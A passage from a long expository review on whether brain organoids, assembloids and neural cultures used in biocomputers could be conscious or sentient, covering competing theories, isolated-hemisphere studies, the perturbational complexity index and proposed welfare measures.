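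Organoids made only of cortical tissue also lack a thalamus, the relay through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. In a fetus, the connections from thalamus to cortex form between about 24 and 28 weeks, and some researchers think conscious pain depends on them. But laboratories have already fused thalamic and cortical organoids, which grew connections in both directions, and one set of fused organoids, called an assembloid, models an entire pain pathway.

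Without a body, an organoid lacks more than senses. According to Kosik, a fetal brain receives blood from a beating heart, hunger signals from a gut, and feedback from the fetus's movements. A brain in a body also helps keep that body alive by regulating it, which an organoid cannot do.

Kosik also doubts that DishBrain learned to play *Pong*, which many people take as a hint of a mind. It is hard to see how a culture could interpret a pulse as reinforcement, and Kosik thinks the experiment showed only that stimulation can change connections, with weak statistical support. The 2026 grid-world study answers part of this complaint, because it used 26 cultures and repeated its tests of the best settings, but it doesn't show that the pulses meant anything to the cultures. Kosik also thinks a system could learn without being conscious, in which case even clear proof of learning would not settle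 whether the cultures can feel anything.

### Theories that already allow it

Niikawa and colleagues conclude that existing organoids could be conscious according to some theories. They reach this conclusion largely because they consider every theory that academics, including philosophers, seriously discuss.

According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it generates information as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately, a quantity written Φ. Even a photodiode, a simple component that detects light, can have the right kind of structure. Niikawa and colleagues think the theory implies that current organoids are conscious, since their activity suggests a primitive version of that structure, though an organoid without feedback loops would not be conscious on this theory. Panpsychists hold that the smallest physical entities are conscious. Many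 also believe that flies, plants and bacteria have experiences, so it would be odd for them to exclude organoids. Biological naturalists, who stress how consciousness evolved and develops, might count an organoid's human genes and partly human development as evidence that it is conscious.

Birch excludes the full version of integrated information theory from the views that should guide policy, because experiments don't support it and it would also make kidney and heart organoids conscious. Croxford and Bayne add that anyone who takes precautions over organoids on such grounds should also take them over thermostats. Even if such theories are true, they give no special reason to worry about neural tissue.

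Integrated information theory and panpsychism give even less reason to worry about suffering. According to Birch, supporters of integrated information theory have not yet explained what makes an experience feel good or bad. Niikawa and colleagues note that no panpsychist explicitly claims that microphysical entities are sentient. If either theory were true, an organoid might have some experience and still have no welfare on the hedonist view.

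### A honeybee's worth of neurons

Birch rejects small size as a reason to doubt that organoids are sentient, though sceptics often cite it. A bee has only about a million neurons and is a sentience candidate. Some organoids already have that many, and researchers hope to grow ones with ten million. FinalSpark's organoids have about 10,000 neurons each, around 1% of a bee's total.

Counting neurons can't establish sentience either. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet scientists have found no evidence that it produces conscious experience. People born without one have trouble with movement, but their minds can otherwise develop normally. A bee's million neurons form a brain with specialised parts, connected to eyes, antennae and legs. An organoid with the same number has no such organisation, so comparing it with a bee shows only that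 a small number of neurons is not a good reason to dismiss organoids.

### How far organoids can mature

An organoid's age could matter more than its size. Over ten months, organoids grown by Trujillo and colleagues developed increasingly strong and frequent bursts of activity, with some similarities to the brain waves of premature babies. Birch calls the finding a "wake-up call" but stresses that it doesn't make the organoids equivalent to infant brains. The review *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes organoids that survived for more than nine months and contained cells that responded to light. Other organoids have grown optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes develop. Some organoids can therefore sense light, although reacting to light is far from seeing.

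Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has kept organoids alive for five years. Gene activity in their cells continued to mature, and chemical marks on their DNA changed in step with their time in culture. When the team mixed dividing cells from old and young organoids, the cells from old organoids skipped the early types of neuron and produced late ones. Individual cells can therefore continue a human developmental programme for years outside a body. This doesn't show that the cells form the large-scale circuits that most theories require.

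The organoids in biocomputers are much younger. By the figures that FinalSpark published in 2024, even the longest-lived died at about six months.

Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that brain organoids could become conscious soon. They note that heart organoids begin to beat once they are mature enough, and that brain organoids also organise themselves, following the same genetic programme that produces consciousness in a fetus. They ask why consciousness, of all the brain's functions, should fail to appear as organoids mature. They add that gene activity in organoids can resemble that of a fetal brain at up to 24 weeks, just before connections from the thalamus reach the cortex. They expect engineers to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as the lack of blood vessels, and point out that researchers once doubted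 whether the human nervous system could develop outside an embryo.

The comparison with the heart is weak. A single heart muscle cell can beat, so a ball of them needs little organisation to do the same. On most theories, consciousness depends on how large numbers of neurons work together, which is what organoids reproduce worst. The genetic programme also never works alone in a fetus because, as Croxford and Bayne stress, a body and a womb shape the brain throughout.

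Wood and colleagues put the burden of proof on the sceptics, while Croxford and Bayne put it on the other side. Neither position is evidence about how likely consciousness is. Wood and colleagues make a good case against confident claims that organoids will never be conscious, and they accept that a mature organoid might be an "empty house", with the right networks but no experience.

### Cortex cut off inside the skull

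The closest natural comparison with an organoid is a piece of human cortex disconnected from everything else. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, ask whether such tissue could be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a conscious state that sensory input doesn't shape and movement can't express. Their possible examples are organoids, brains kept alive outside the skull, and cortex disconnected by an operation called hemispherotomy.

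Surgeons perform hemispherotomies to treat severe epilepsy, often in children. They cut the connections between the diseased hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain so that seizures can't spread. The isolated cortex stays in the skull with its blood supply. The patient wakes up and uses the other hemisphere to talk, move and think. Nobody can question the isolated cortex, and it can't control any muscles.

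Brain scans leave open the possibility that a surgically isolated hemisphere is aware. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports resting scans of 26 patients who had the operation and 24 healthy people. The researchers looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people daydream, remember or plan. Only eight isolated hemispheres had little enough damage to these regions for analysis. In those eight, activity in the regions still rose and fell together much as it did in healthy people, although the normal opposition between this network and other areas was weaker. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so they don't claim to have found awareness.

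Electrical recordings suggest the opposite. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from ten awake children, made up to a year before surgery and between about seven months and three years after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The team removed every stretch with signs of epileptic activity, leaving at least three minutes per recording.

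Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. Power at frequency f follows roughly

P(f) = k × f^β

where k is a constant and β is the exponent. It is normally negative. A more negative β means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

After surgery, β became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children but did not change significantly on the opposite side. The team compared these values with recordings from 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime nap. Values from the opposite side resembled those of wakefulness. Although the children who had surgery were awake, values from the isolated side fell between those of N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements). Activity on that side had already been slightly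 slower than normal before the operation, but only about as slow as in very light sleep.

This result deserves more weight than the scans, because the default-mode network can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma. Slow waves reflect cortical neurons falling silent together, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness needs. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, who had first raised the possibility of islands, and their co-authors conclude that the pattern fits absent or reduced awareness, but they don't treat it as proof. In one large survey, people reported some experience after about 30% of awakenings from deep (N3) sleep. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small area that remains active.

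Isolated cortex has nearly every advantage over an organoid, including proper layers, a blood supply and a past as part of a conscious child's brain. If even this tissue falls into something like deep sleep when it loses its inputs, a small ball of immature cortex seems less likely to be aware. The healthy hemisphere also supports Birch's emphasis on the brainstem, because it stayed awake after losing its connections to the other hemisphere but keeping those to the structures below.

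Small slabs of isolated animal cortex are silent for long periods, while larger ones produce continuous slow waves. The organoids that Trujillo and colleagues recorded also alternated between long quiet periods and short bursts. This may be the simple rhythm that isolated cortical tissue settles into, although immature tissue could produce a similar pattern for other reasons.

The recordings don't test Croxford and Bayne's argument, because the isolated hemisphere spent years in a body. If researchers found awareness in the hemisphere, that would undermine Birch's argument, since it would mean that human cortex can be conscious without a brainstem. Croxford and Bayne could accept the finding and still deny that organoids are conscious.

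### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

Scepticism about experience is easiest to defend for flat cultures, which lack a brainstem, a thalamus and nearly all of a brain's architecture. The evidence about long maturation and resemblance to a fetal brain comes from three-dimensional tissue and doesn't apply to them. Only theories that attribute experience very widely, such as integrated information theory and panpsychism, give a reason to suspect it in an ordinary flat culture.

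How likely an organoid is to feel anything depends a lot on how the laboratory grew it. Wood and colleagues limit their warning to assembloids and to "unguided" organoids, which develop several kinds of brain region. They exclude organoids that model a single region, because these may lack the connections between regions that consciousness seems to need. FinalSpark's organoids seem closer to the single-region type because their gene activity resembles that of the forebrain, so the warning may not cover the tissue in the Braille study. Unguided organoids are also less like whole brains than their nickname, "whole-brain organoids", suggests. Croxford and Bayne note that their cell types appear in random places and proportions, and that a region may appear twice or not at all.

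Assembloids challenge the sceptical case most, because researchers can deliberately add the missing parts. They have already combined neural organoids with retinal, spinal and vascular ones. In one experiment that Birch describes, organoids that had grown for a year sent nerve fibres into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract. Joining organoids does not by itself add the missing parts, though, and the Tokyo networks gained connections but no senses or brainstem.

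Birch would disagree with Croxford and Bayne about an assembloid that had a working brainstem but no body. Birch would call it a sentience candidate because, although destroying the brainstem ends sentience in a person, nobody knows whether removing the body but leaving the brainstem intact would do the same. Croxford and Bayne reply that even the best-known midbrain theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Björn Merker, requires a midbrain that combines information about a body with information about its surroundings. Without a body, the midbrain would have nothing to combine. They may be right about Merker's theory, but Birch's position is the safer guide to policy because it doesn't depend on a particular reading of a single theory.

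### Does a simulated body change the answer?

A closed loop gives tissue something like senses and movement, so it might seem to remove Croxford and Bayne's main objections. The cultures that steered the grid-world agent, for example, had a kind of sensorimotor history. Kosik thinks people might take the possibility of consciousness in organoids more seriously if the organoids had robotic attachments, closed loops and more brain-like circuits.

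The cultures had only a limited history of interaction, however. They entered the loop after they had matured, and spent an average of about 150 hours each in it. Croxford and Bayne's argument is about how a brain develops, and these networks had largely formed before they had any body to control. Their only sensory input was one number at a time. Croxford and Bayne don't say how much interaction would be enough, so their constraint doesn't settle the question, but a few days of this is very little compared with what shapes even a fetal brain.

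The simulated body also gave the culture nothing to regulate. When the agent reached food, the culture received pulses but no nutrients, and when the agent hit a wall, the culture suffered no physical damage. The machine's life support fed the cells equally well whether the agent succeeded or failed. The culture therefore didn't have to keep itself alive, which is the most important part of having a body on theories that tie feeling to staying alive.

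The loop is a bigger problem for the argument about representation. In the Braille study, only the classifier used the organoids' spikes to stand for letters, so the tissue was in the same position as the seaweed. In the grid world, software still assigned a meaning to each spike, but the result came back to the culture and could change how it fired next. If anything there uses representations, it is more plausibly the tissue and software together than the tissue alone. Niikawa and colleagues are similarly unsure what the enactive theory would imply for an organoid that could move a body around a tank.

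None of this affects Birch's argument. Putting a flat culture in a closed loop with a simulated body doesn't give it a brainstem or sleep-wake cycles. The loop is therefore a reason to be only slightly less certain that the CL1 feels nothing than that the same culture in an ordinary dish feels nothing. If an assembloid had a working brainstem and controlled a body from early in its development, it would be a sentience candidate under Birch's rule, and Croxford and Bayne's arguments would no longer exclude it.

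## Which measurements could detect experience in tissue that cannot behave?

No existing measurement could establish that a neural organoid feels something. Researchers have developed a fairly reliable way to detect experience in patients who can't speak or move, the perturbational complexity index, but they calibrated it on people who could say afterwards whether they had been having experiences. An organoid can't report anything, so interpreting any result from tissue requires a theory of experience, and the existing theories conflict. These measurements also don't show whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

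### How the complexity index works

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the index in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They start from the idea that a conscious brain has both integration, meaning that distant areas influence one another, and differentiation, meaning that different areas do different things. To capture both at once, they disturb the brain and measure how complex its response is.

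1. A magnetic coil against the scalp induces a brief current in one patch of cortex. The team repeats the pulse 150 times or more and averages the responses.
2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse, and software estimates where in the cortex the signals came from.
3. The software turns the response into a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A cell contains a 1 if activity there was clearly stronger than chance fluctuations would produce, and a 0 otherwise.
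4. A compression method called Lempel–Ziv counts how many different chunks it needs to describe the grid.
5. The software divides that count by roughly the number of chunks that a random grid would need, if it had the same size and the same share of ones.

Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), who adapted the index for neural cultures in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, write the calculation like this:

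PCI = C / (H × L / log L)

C is the number of chunks and L is the number of cells in the grid. H is the entropy of the grid, −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₀ log₂ p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of ones and zeros. H equals 1 when half the cells are ones and approaches 0 when nearly all cells are the same.

A tiny example has four places and four moments.

| Place | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
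| 2 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |

In both responses, every place is active for two of the four moments, so the total activity is the same. Reading each grid down its columns, one moment after another, gives a line of 16 digits. The method splits this line into chunks, ending each one as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred earlier. An earlier match may overlap the current chunk, so a long run of identical digits adds very few chunks. Any digits left at the end count as a last chunk.

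- A: 1 · 11111110 · 0000000, which makes three chunks
- B: 1 · 0 · 001 · 101 · 0011011 · 0, which makes six

Both grids have L = 16 and H = 1, so the divisor is the same and B scores twice as high as A. The same principle applies to real grids, which have thousands of cells. A grid compresses well if the response stays near the coil, because most cells are then zeros, or if the whole cortex switches on and off together, because the grid then resembles A.

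Casali and colleagues recorded both kinds of simple response in one sleeping volunteer. When the volunteer was awake, the response to one pulse had scored 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a brief, local response. A pulse nearly twice as strong produced a large wave across much of the cortex, with many regions responding in the same way. The two responses during sleep scored 0.21 and 0.23.

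### The threshold for patients

Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy volunteers, who scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake. Scores in deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics fell between 0.12 and 0.31. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. The index can therefore be high in someone who is doing nothing and barely perceiving their surroundings, which is why it appeals to organoid researchers.

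Researchers now use 0.31 as the cut-off on the perturbational complexity index. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva et al., 2020) explains that this value perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states in a reference group. The conscious states included ketamine anaesthesia, under which people may stop responding but still have experiences. Sinitsyn's team then tested the cut-off on brain-injured patients in Moscow, and 11 of the 12 who showed faint but reliable signs of awareness scored above it.

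Another 11 patients showed only reflexes, and four of them also scored above 0.31. Six months later, one of the four had begun to show signs of awareness, two had not improved, and the team did not know how the fourth was doing. Nobody can tell whether the two who had not improved had hidden awareness or the index was wrong. Any high score from an organoid would leave the same doubt, and the case for awareness is stronger in a patient, whose human brain used to be conscious.

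### From patients to slices and cultures

In *Cerebral organoids* (2018), Lavazza and Massimini proposed testing organoids with the index, which Massimini had helped develop for patients. An electrode array would replace the coil and the scalp electrodes. They thought organoids were more likely to become somewhat sentient one day than to be sentient already, and argued that a glimpse of sentience would call for an ethical debate about using them.

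However, the array would need enough electrodes. The standard index for patients requires at least 60 recording channels, according to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, although a newer version works with fewer and is only slightly less sensitive. On FinalSpark's platform, the grid would have only eight rows, one per electrode, and would miss most of whatever complexity the tissue had.

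The index carries over to other mammals. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that it collapsed when rats went from wakefulness to general anaesthesia. But rats are whole animals that behave when awake, so the experiments on isolated tissue are more relevant to biocomputers.

*Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* (Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues, 2021) measured perturbational complexity in thin slices of ferret visual cortex. Untreated slices produced slow waves like those of deep sleep and scored about 0.10. The team then added two drugs that imitate the brain's arousal chemicals, cooled the slices slightly and lowered the calcium around them. The activity became irregular, more like that of an awake brain, and the score rose to 0.14. The index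 detected a change in how the cortex was working that usually accompanies waking in an intact animal, but few people would conclude that the slices had become conscious.

Colombi and colleagues tried something similar with nine flat cultures of rat neurons. They sent 120 pulses into each of two sites per culture, then added carbachol, a drug that imitates the arousal chemical acetylcholine, and repeated the pulses. Carbachol weakened the slow waves, as it does in slices. But the index rose by only 22%, whereas in people it roughly doubles between deep sleep and wakefulness. Without one unusual culture, the rise was 11%, which was not statistically significant. In that culture the drug had reduced the number of active cells, which made H smaller and so raised the index without making the pattern any richer. Colombi and colleagues suspect that randomly connected neurons lack the architecture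 for complex responses, however strongly a drug arouses them.

In another of these cultures, the index rose from 0.22 to 0.35. A patient who scored 0.35 would count as probably conscious, but Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing the values with human ones because the techniques and the scale are so different. A laboratory would be seriously mistaken to announce that an organoid had passed the test for consciousness because it scored 0.35.

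Tissue would need its own threshold. Researchers found the human threshold by comparing known conscious states with known unconscious ones, but they have no tissue that they know to be conscious. In January 2026, *Beyond mimicry* proposed extending the index to organoids and digital systems, and described complexity that rises with the demands of a task as "clear evidence of consciousness-related processing". Results from the slices and cultures don't support that much confidence. A low score in tissue that researchers had tried to arouse would be more informative, because it would suggest that the tissue lacks something that conscious human brains have.

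### Brain waves like those of premature babies

In the best-known measurement on organoids, Trujillo and colleagues (2019) compared their organoids' spontaneous bursts with the brain waves of premature babies. They trained a machine-learning model on recordings from 39 babies to estimate a baby's age from features such as the frequency of bursts and the length of the gaps between them. When they gave the model the same features from the organoids, its estimates for the older ones tracked how long the tissue had been growing.

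This is a good result about development, and it suggests that some of the timing of early brain activity follows a genetic programme that doesn't need a body. As a test for experience, it has several weaknesses. The model used a short list of features, and two signals can match on those while differing in everything else. The babies' signals came through the skull from an entire brain, while the organoids' came from electrodes touching a small piece of tissue. Neuroscientists also disagree about what premature babies experience, so even a perfect match would compare the organoids with another uncertain case. The study did not compare conscious and unconscious babies, so it could not show which features, if any, are associated with experience.

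*Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* later overstated the finding. It says that six-month-old organoids showed activity resembling that of mid-to-late-stage fetuses, but the babies in the study had already been born. *‘Consciousnessoids’*, an essay on using organoids to study consciousness, describes such recordings of spontaneous activity as interesting but inconclusive, and the complexity index as more promising.

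### Sustained rhythms

Strong synchrony across the cortex is common when consciousness is absent, although rhythms do help to distinguish one state from another in people. Casali and colleagues list deep sleep, anaesthesia and generalised seizures as examples. Journalists often report steady, coordinated waves in an organoid as a hint of a mind, but such waves do not by themselves show that it has experiences. The ferret slices spontaneously produced a slow rhythm, about once every two seconds.

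Rhythms can help show whether a person is having experiences at a given moment because researchers already know that a human cortex can support experience. They don't yet know whether an organoid can support it at all. If the tissue has never been conscious, a slow rhythm isn't sleep in the ordinary sense, and a fast, irregular one doesn't necessarily indicate wakefulness.

### Response to anaesthetics

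Anaesthetics remove consciousness in people, so researchers could give one to an organoid and see whether its activity changes as human brain activity does. When six volunteers received increasing doses of propofol, their complexity scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.42 under light sedation and to 0.30 or below once they were unconscious.

These drugs act on receptors, and tissue can have the receptors without having any experience for the drug to remove. Propofol and midazolam strengthen inhibition between neurons. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues, combining their slices with a computer model, found that complexity was highest at a normal level of inhibition and fell when inhibition became either weaker or stronger. Propofol should therefore reduce complexity in an organoid with working inhibitory connections, whether or not the organoid feels anything. If complexity didn't fall, that would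 be better evidence that the organoid is immature than that it lacks experience.

Comparing propofol with ketamine would be a better experiment, since people often have vivid experiences under ketamine. But ketamine acts mainly on a different receptor, so any difference in how the tissue responds might again have a purely chemical explanation.

### Integrated information

Under integrated information theory, the obvious measurement is Φ, but nobody can calculate it for real neural tissue. The calculation compares the whole system with the parts produced by dividing it, and the number of possible divisions grows enormously as the system gets larger. There are 2⁵⁹ − 1 ways to divide just 60 electrodes into two groups, more than 500 quadrillion, and each electrode picks up several neurons. Casali and colleagues noted that existing measures of this type worked only for simple simulated systems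 or under very restrictive assumptions. They designed their index to be usable in hospitals.

Researchers can estimate related quantities by sampling. Colombi and colleagues measured how much information different groups of electrodes shared during spontaneous activity, using 100 random divisions at each of six sizes. After the cultures received carbachol, this measure rose by about 130%, even though the same cultures' responses to pulses had hardly changed. They suspect that the neurons had become noisier and more independent. If they had measured only spontaneous activity, they might have concluded that the drug had made the cultures much more like an awake brain.

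Lavazza's 2020 paper *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* bases the case for measuring organoids on integrated information theory. This is a weaker basis than the index has in patients, where even someone who rejects the theory can trust the index because its results agree with what people report. Organoids cannot report anything, so the inference depends entirely on the theory.

### Indicators from other theories

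A more flexible approach is to check tissue for the features that matter under each serious theory, as Kosik did. The laboratory then doesn't have to choose a theory, and tissue that met the criteria of several theories would deserve more attention than tissue that met the criteria of one.

*Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* points out that nearly all the leading theories rely on data from neurotypical adults who can report their own experience. A feature that accompanies experience in those adults might be necessary for it, but it might instead be specific to how adult human brains produce experience, or be part of the process of reporting it. The presence or absence of the feature therefore may not show whether an organoid is conscious.

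Some indicators of consciousness are unreliable even in adults. Supporters of global workspace theory have often used the P300, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a noticeable stimulus, but Casali and colleagues note that it can be absent in conscious people and present in unconscious people. Researchers therefore have little reason to rely on it in tissue with no ears or eyes.

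### Testing the tests on simple cultures

In *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues propose using very simple tissue to find out which measures of experience are worthless. They want researchers to look for each candidate measure in people, in animals and in neural cultures that software connects to a simulated environment. They include cultures because a person who reports an experience also uses language, attention and memory, and it is very hard to separate the brain activity behind those from the activity behind the experience.

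Kagan and colleagues give the example of criticality, a balance between order and disorder in neural activity. Some researchers have proposed it as a sign of consciousness and a useful clinical index. But flat neural cultures also show it, especially when they are in a closed loop with a simulated game. Kagan and colleagues conclude that criticality alone can't show that something is conscious.

This is a sensible way to eliminate weak measures, but it depends on the reasonable assumption that flat cultures have no experience. The method therefore can't discover experience in a flat culture, because the researchers will reject any measure that gives a positive result there. Someone who thought these cultures might be conscious could take the same result as evidence that they are.

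Kagan and colleagues suggest that if a marker appears in people but not in animals or cultures, the phenomenon it is meant to detect may require structures unique to humans. But its absence from cultures doesn't make it a reliable measure of experience, because it could equally be a marker of something else unique to humans, such as the ability to describe an experience.

Kagan and Loeffler also declare that they work for Cortical Labs and have an interest in related patents, and that Kagan owns shares. If a measure is rejected because it appears in a flat culture, critics can no longer cite it as evidence that the company's machines may have experience. This conflict of interest doesn't make the argument about criticality wrong, but it is a good reason for other laboratories to choose the measures, and to decide before an experiment which result would count as evidence of experience and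 which would count against the measure.

Kagan and colleagues also propose making cultures more complex step by step to find out when a feature seen in people first appears. This could teach researchers a lot about what the feature requires. But if the feature does depend on experience, researchers will have created experience in the first culture that shows it.

### Melloni's proposal and the 2026 critique

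In November 2026, the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene proposed an experimental framework for testing whether organoids are conscious, in a special issue of the journal *Neuron*. *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (Weiler, 2026), an article from Ruhr University Bochum, reports that Melloni doesn't believe organoids are conscious now. But the technology is developing so quickly that she can imagine them becoming conscious, and she wants scientists to work out now how to test for it. She and her colleagues also support an international body to regulate organoid research.

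Preparing tests early makes sense, because a laboratory that has just built a surprising assembloid will be under pressure to choose whichever test suits its interests. Whether the science is good enough to supply a test is a harder question. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) still describe the biophysical basis of consciousness as a substantial challenge for the century.

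Another paper in *Neuron*, published earlier in 2026, is much more pessimistic. Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux argue that most supposed markers of consciousness track a general capacity to process information. Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?* describes their reasoning. In a typical experiment, researchers show someone a picture and quickly cover it with another, so that the person doesn't consciously see the first. They compare the brain's activity with what happens when the person does see it. But the second picture also keeps the brain from fully processing the first, so the difference between the two recordings may reflect processing and have little to do with experience.

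The four authors take no position on whether organoids are conscious, but they argue that a positive result on a current marker would not show consciousness. If they are right, the risk of misreading such a result is especially high with biocomputers. Engineers train this tissue to process information, and it could satisfy more markers simply by getting better at that task.

Supporters of the complexity index can partly answer this objection, because its validation compared whole states and didn't depend on hidden pictures or any task. The index stayed high in dreamers and in people under ketamine, who were taking in little from their surroundings. Boly (2026) is more positive about the field. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, she says that researchers have clarified the core requirements for conscious states and that the index is moving towards clinical use. She also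 holds that consciousness and cognition need different types of explanation, although they go together in people.

That reply answers the complaint about sensory processing better than the wider one. A dreaming brain processes little from outside, but it still does more processing overall than a brain in deep sleep or under propofol. The volunteers' experience and their brains' general capacity for processing rose and fell together, so the index could be tracking either. This hardly matters to a doctor, because the two nearly always go together in human patients, but they might not in laboratory-grown tissue.

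Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues recommend studying people whose conscious experience differs from what their brains process. Patients with blindsight, for instance, have damage to the visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can respond to objects there. A measure that tracked what these patients experience, rather than everything their brains process, would be a real improvement on the present ones. But researchers know only from the patients' reports that they don't see the objects, and no organoid can give such a report.

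## How could one tell whether tissue is faring well or badly?

Even if a laboratory had good reason to think that one of its organoids was sentient, the staff wouldn't know whether the organoid was comfortable or miserable, or what to change if it was miserable. Browning and Veit (2023) have discussed this problem most fully so far, in *The welfare of brain organoids*. They set aside whether organoids are sentient and ask what would make life go better or worse for one that was. Their paper proposes measures but reports no experiments, so the evidence for those measures comes from people and animals.

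### Why methods for animals don't carry over

Animal welfare scientists also study beings that can't describe their feelings. They watch what an animal does, measure bodily signs such as weight and stress hormones, and use the living conditions of its wild relatives as a guide to what it needs.

These methods fail for neural tissue. An organoid has no behaviour to observe. A closed loop gives a culture something like behaviour, but an engineer decides which spikes turn the agent left, so steering away from a wall does not show that the culture dislikes walls. An organoid has no glands to release stress hormones and no wild relatives for comparison, and Browning and Veit doubt that normal human living conditions are any guide to what is good for a ball of human neurons. Biologists can also ask what an animal's ancestors needed to notice and pursue, but human neurons evolved as parts of whole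 people, who needed food, safety and company.

Researchers would also have to check any replacement measure. Bateson (2015), in *Cumulative stress in research animals*, warns that such checks easily become circular, because researchers must already know which experiences are bad to show that a measure responds to them. Bateson proposes starting with people, who can report their moods, and extending to animals only measures that track mood in people. This is fairly safe for a rat, which has most of the same organs and hormones as a person and visibly avoids what hurts it, but much riskier for tissue that shares only some cell types with a person.

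### Signs that tissue could feel good or bad

A sentient organoid might have only neutral experiences. Browning and Veit therefore look for evidence that its experiences feel good or bad, as well as evidence of sentience. They suggest examining brain pathways, learning and chemical transmitters.

Browning and Veit describe a pleasure system in the human brain, a set of pathways that become active during very different kinds of pleasure. They would assume that a human organoid without these pathways could not feel good or bad. Other species might produce such feelings with different wiring, but Browning and Veit think human tissue would need something close to the human arrangement. Finding the pathways would be weaker evidence that an organoid can feel good or bad than their absence would be that it cannot. Browning and Veit cite Joseph LeDoux's work on fear, which suggests that the pathways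 behind the body's fear reactions are not quite the same as those behind the feeling.

In 2023 they thought it very questionable that any organoid had such pathways. Researchers studying disease have since come closer to building them. *Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders* describes assembloids that join tissue resembling the striatum and the midbrain and recreate dopamine circuits between them. In a whole brain, these circuits help to control movement and motivated behaviour. *Recreating the human brain* describes a similar combination of cortex and striatum. One can therefore no longer dismiss valence in all neural tissue on the grounds that it lacks reward circuits.

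Browning and Veit's argument from learning applies only to tissue that is already a plausible candidate for sentience. If such tissue also learns from reward and punishment, they think we can infer that it has the good and bad experiences that normally accompany reward and punishment. This inference assumes that the tissue's experiences are involved in its learning. But an organoid might see flashes of light while a separate, unfelt process adjusted its connections. Browning and Veit would find the evidence much more convincing if an organoid used reward pathways to learn complex associations. That standard is reasonable because it combines evidence about the tissue's pathways with evidence about what it can learn.

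Dopamine and serotonin serve many functions in the brain, so finding them in tissue is only weak evidence of valence, though their absence would make valence unlikely. Organoids can already produce cells that develop into midbrain dopamine neurons. A chemical test would also have to establish whether the tissue made the dopamine itself. In the FinalSpark experiment, flashes of light released dopamine that staff had added to the dish.

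### What a brain without a body might feel

Many familiar feelings depend on a body. Hunger, for example, requires signals from the gut and hormones in the blood. Other feelings may depend on upbringing. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people are born with only a few basic feelings and construct the rest through learning and culture. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed a longer list of basic emotions that humans share with other animals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. Browning and Veit recommend concentrating on basic feelings like these because organoids are so simple. Even this list may be too long, since it is hard to see what care or play would be in tissue that has never encountered another creature.

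Brain tissue has no nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage, so Browning and Veit think cutting or prodding an organoid is unlikely to hurt it. They don't rule out pain, because people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. A pain circuit in an organoid might likewise become active without injury. The comparison is loose, though, because a person with phantom pain has a brain that developed in a body.

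Because it is so uncertain which feelings an organoid can have, Browning and Veit suggest that its keepers should act as though it can have a particular feeling if there is a non-negligible chance that it can. If nobody can identify particular feelings, they suggest that researchers can still try to sort conditions into those the tissue finds rewarding and those it finds aversive.

### The pain pathway in a dish

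In April 2025, Sergiu Pasca's team at Stanford University published an assembloid that models the route by which pain signals travel from the skin to the brain. It is the best test so far of the difference between pain and nociception, the detection and signalling of harmful stimuli. Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish*, describes how the team made it. They grew four kinds of organoid from human skin cells, each nearly 2.5 millimetres across and containing close to a million cells, and placed them in a row:

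1. A sensory organoid stood for the dorsal root ganglion, the cluster of neurons that receives signals from the skin.
2. A spinal organoid stood for the back part of the spinal cord.
3. A thalamic organoid stood for the brain's relay station.
4. A cortical organoid stood for the area that processes touch and other bodily sensations.

After about 100 days, the organoids had fused into a strip about a centimetre long. Waves of activity began to travel spontaneously along it from the sensory end to the cortical end. When the team applied capsaicin, which makes chillies burn, to the sensory organoid, waves followed immediately.

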